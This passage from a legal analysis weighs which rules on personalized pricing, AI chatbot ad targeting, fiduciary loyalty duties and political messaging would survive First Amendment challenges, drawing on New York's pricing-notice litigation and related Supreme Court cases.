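A better rule would name the data that sellers may not use to choose when to send a paid offer, such as typing patterns, heart rate, or messages about death, debt or illness. An inspector would then not have to decide what the software had inferred. The rule would have about an even chance of surviving a court challenge, and a better one if the state could show that these offers cause financial losses.

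### New York's pricing notice

A notice rule has the easiest legal path because it adds to what people know. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which the legislature passed in May 2025, is the clearest test so far. When an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set the price that customer sees, the seller must put this notice beside the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Personal data includes anything a company could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device, so a shop's own record of past purchases counts. The law exempts insurers, many financial firms and discounts for existing subscribers. Only the attorney general can enforce it, after sending a warning letter, and a court may impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

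The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025. Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, dismissed the suit on October 8. His opinion appears in the federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026). The retailers relied on *Sorrell* because the law covers only some sellers. Rakoff replied that *Sorrell* concerned a restriction on speech, while a disclosure rule promotes the flow of information. He added that the retailers had found no case applying *Sorrell* to a disclosure rule.

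He applied the lenient *Zauderer* test instead. The notice was factual because a seller must print it only when it is true, which made it "necessarily accurate" (opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2025). People may disagree about whether personalized pricing is good, but the fact that a seller uses it is not controversial. Rakoff compared the notice to calorie counts on menus, which the Second Circuit had upheld even though restaurants did not want to emphasize calories. New York did not need empirical data to justify the notice, and it could exempt insurers and banks because a disclosure rule may address only part of a problem.

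The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, as MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling* (2025) reports. In its brief, the National Retail Federation argues that a true sentence can still mislead. It says customers may think they are paying more when its members mostly use data to offer discounts, or may imagine the shop has their medical records when it knows only what they bought there. The retailers' best point is that Rakoff rejected these claims before they could survey customers. A survey showing that most readers misunderstand the notice would be a serious problem for the state. New York could answer that if some customers get a discount because of their data, the others are paying more because of theirs.

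The appeal still appears to be open. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that filed a brief for the retailers, lists it as pending on its page *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025).

New York may drop the notice before the court rules. In June 2026 the legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the notice with a ban on personalized pricing and fine repeat violations up to $20,000, or the profit from the violation if greater, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). New York City's council passed its own ban on November 12, and New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle already had similar ones. The council cited a whistleblower's claim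 that a ride-hailing app charged riders more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home.

A ban on charging such a customer more regulates a price, which courts usually treat as conduct rather than speech. But in September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni blocked a provision of another New York law that barred landlords from setting rents on the advice of certain software. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, reports that she treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, found that the provision would probably fail intermediate scrutiny and called the question close. Devlin, a lawyer who advises on advertising, thinks the One Fair Price Act is among the laws most exposed to this reasoning. However, the reasoning fits a law against taking advice better than a law against charging two people different prices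 for the same thing.

A notice rule for AI messages would cover far more than prices. A chatbot uses personal data in almost every reply that draws on what the user said earlier, and most of those replies are not sales pitches. *Zauderer* covers commercial disclosures, and the Congressional Research Service notes that other laws compelling people to convey a particular message are likely to face strict scrutiny. Users would also soon stop reading a notice that appeared on every reply.

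Courts also treat required disclosures of fact differently from required statements of opinion. A federal judge upheld New York's requirement that social media companies disclose their content-moderation policies, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that required such companies to report how they defined hate speech and extremism, because it probably compelled them to give opinions on contentious subjects. The size of a required warning also matters. Friel describes a Ninth Circuit decision against a San Francisco health warning that had to fill at least 20 percent of an advertisement, when the record showed that smaller warnings worked.

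The safest notice would therefore be one short factual sentence on paid messages, such as "We chose this advertisement using your chats from the past month." It would also address the retailers' complaint that "personal data" is too vague. A rule requiring this notice would very likely survive in court, though it might have as little effect as the labels in the book-shopping experiment.

### A duty of loyalty

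Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, argued instead in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that the law could treat online companies somewhat like fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, must legally act for another person's benefit. A lawyer who sells a client's secrets cannot plead freedom of speech, because the client disclosed them in a relationship of trust. Balkin argued that online companies also invite trust and collect information that people cannot easily protect, so the law could impose similar but lighter duties on them. A chatbot that asks about a user's marriage and finances fits this description better than the social networks he had in mind.

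In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that a company cannot be loyal to its users if it earns its money by selling advertisers access to them. Its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Doctors may have conflicts of interest too, but their patients usually pay for the treatment. Khan and Pozen also feared that the idea would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as limits on the advertising business.

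The strongest objection in court would be vagueness. The Ninth Circuit kept blocking California's rule against using children's data in "materially detrimental" ways, and a general duty of loyalty to adults is no clearer. In 2018 the Supreme Court also refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, although it left states free to regulate professional conduct that involves speech.

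Naming the forbidden acts would help most. The Data Care Act, a 2018 Senate bill that never passed, would have barred online services from using data to benefit themselves at a user's expense if the use would cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. The harm clause is fairly clear, but "highly offensive" is not. A legislature could keep only the harm clause and apply the duty only to services that invite people to confide in them. That version would have about an even chance of being upheld.

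Foushee's bill takes nearly the opposite approach by barring chatbot companies from claiming that conversations are confidential. Users would be less likely to mistakenly trust a chatbot, but the state would find it harder to argue that the company had accepted their trust.

Companies could also accept the duty voluntarily. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, suggested in 2016 that Congress offer protection from conflicting state laws in return. A company that accepted would have little basis for a First Amendment challenge, but the companies that most need the duty might be the least likely to accept it.

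### Broad bans and narrow ones

An exemption can invalidate a law that would otherwise stand, though legislators often assume that a narrower rule is safer. In 2015 Congress exempted calls to collect government-backed debts from its ban on automated calls to cell phones. Political consultants who wanted to make such calls sued, arguing that the law now favored one kind of message. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional, but it struck down only the exemption and kept the ban, so the consultants still could not make the calls.

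Vermont's law lost in court largely because it kept prescribing data from marketers and few others. One California law lost because it restricted only one kind of website, and another because it barred Facebook but not ESPN from sending children notifications at night. Other laws lost because they forbade too much. New York's ban on promoting electricity use covered even efficient products such as heat pumps, and Kentucky barred lawyers' targeted letters altogether.

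Laws that survived often covered many users or purposes but restricted only certain data or conduct. Illinois restricts face scans whatever a company's purpose, but lets it publish photographs. Federal law limits nearly everyone's use of driver records, but lets a newspaper describe the same police officers using other sources. Florida's waiting period for lawyers was an exception because it bound only one profession, but it was short and still allowed other advertising.

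A targeting rule should therefore cover a few kinds of record and apply to nearly everyone who wants to use them. Closing chat logs to advertisers, pollsters and researchers may help a law survive in court, but it may also stop useful research. A legislature that adds exceptions could reduce the legal risk by including a clause that tells courts to remove an invalid exception and keep the rest of the law.

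### When the message is political

These rules are less likely to survive in court if the message asks for a vote, because a rule that singles out political messages must pass strict scrutiny. A state would also struggle to regulate what the messages say instead, because current doctrine, Mei argues, protects even AI-generated political misinformation.

Rules about records hold up best if they do not mention politics. A broad opt-in rule for sensitive records might survive when enforced against a campaign, as New Jersey's law on officials' addresses did at trial level when enforced against a fundraising company. The conversation rule covers only marketing, so a candidate could use chats that a retailer could not. Courts would probably strike the rule down if it were extended to campaigns by name.

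Limits on timing would be very hard to defend. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court overturned a law that made it a crime to publish an editorial on election day urging people to vote a certain way. Alabama had argued that voters needed protection from last-minute charges that nobody had time to answer, much like the argument for protecting people at a weak moment. A loyalty duty would be even harder to defend, because a judge would have to decide which political answer served the user's interests.

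Requiring a notice remains the most promising rule. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate campaign spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, a requirement that political advertisements identify their sponsors. Requiring a campaign to add that it chose the recipient using personal data goes further, and perhaps has a slightly better than even chance of being upheld. The duty should fall on the campaign, since Maryland lost in court when it imposed disclosure duties on the publishers that carried the advertisements.
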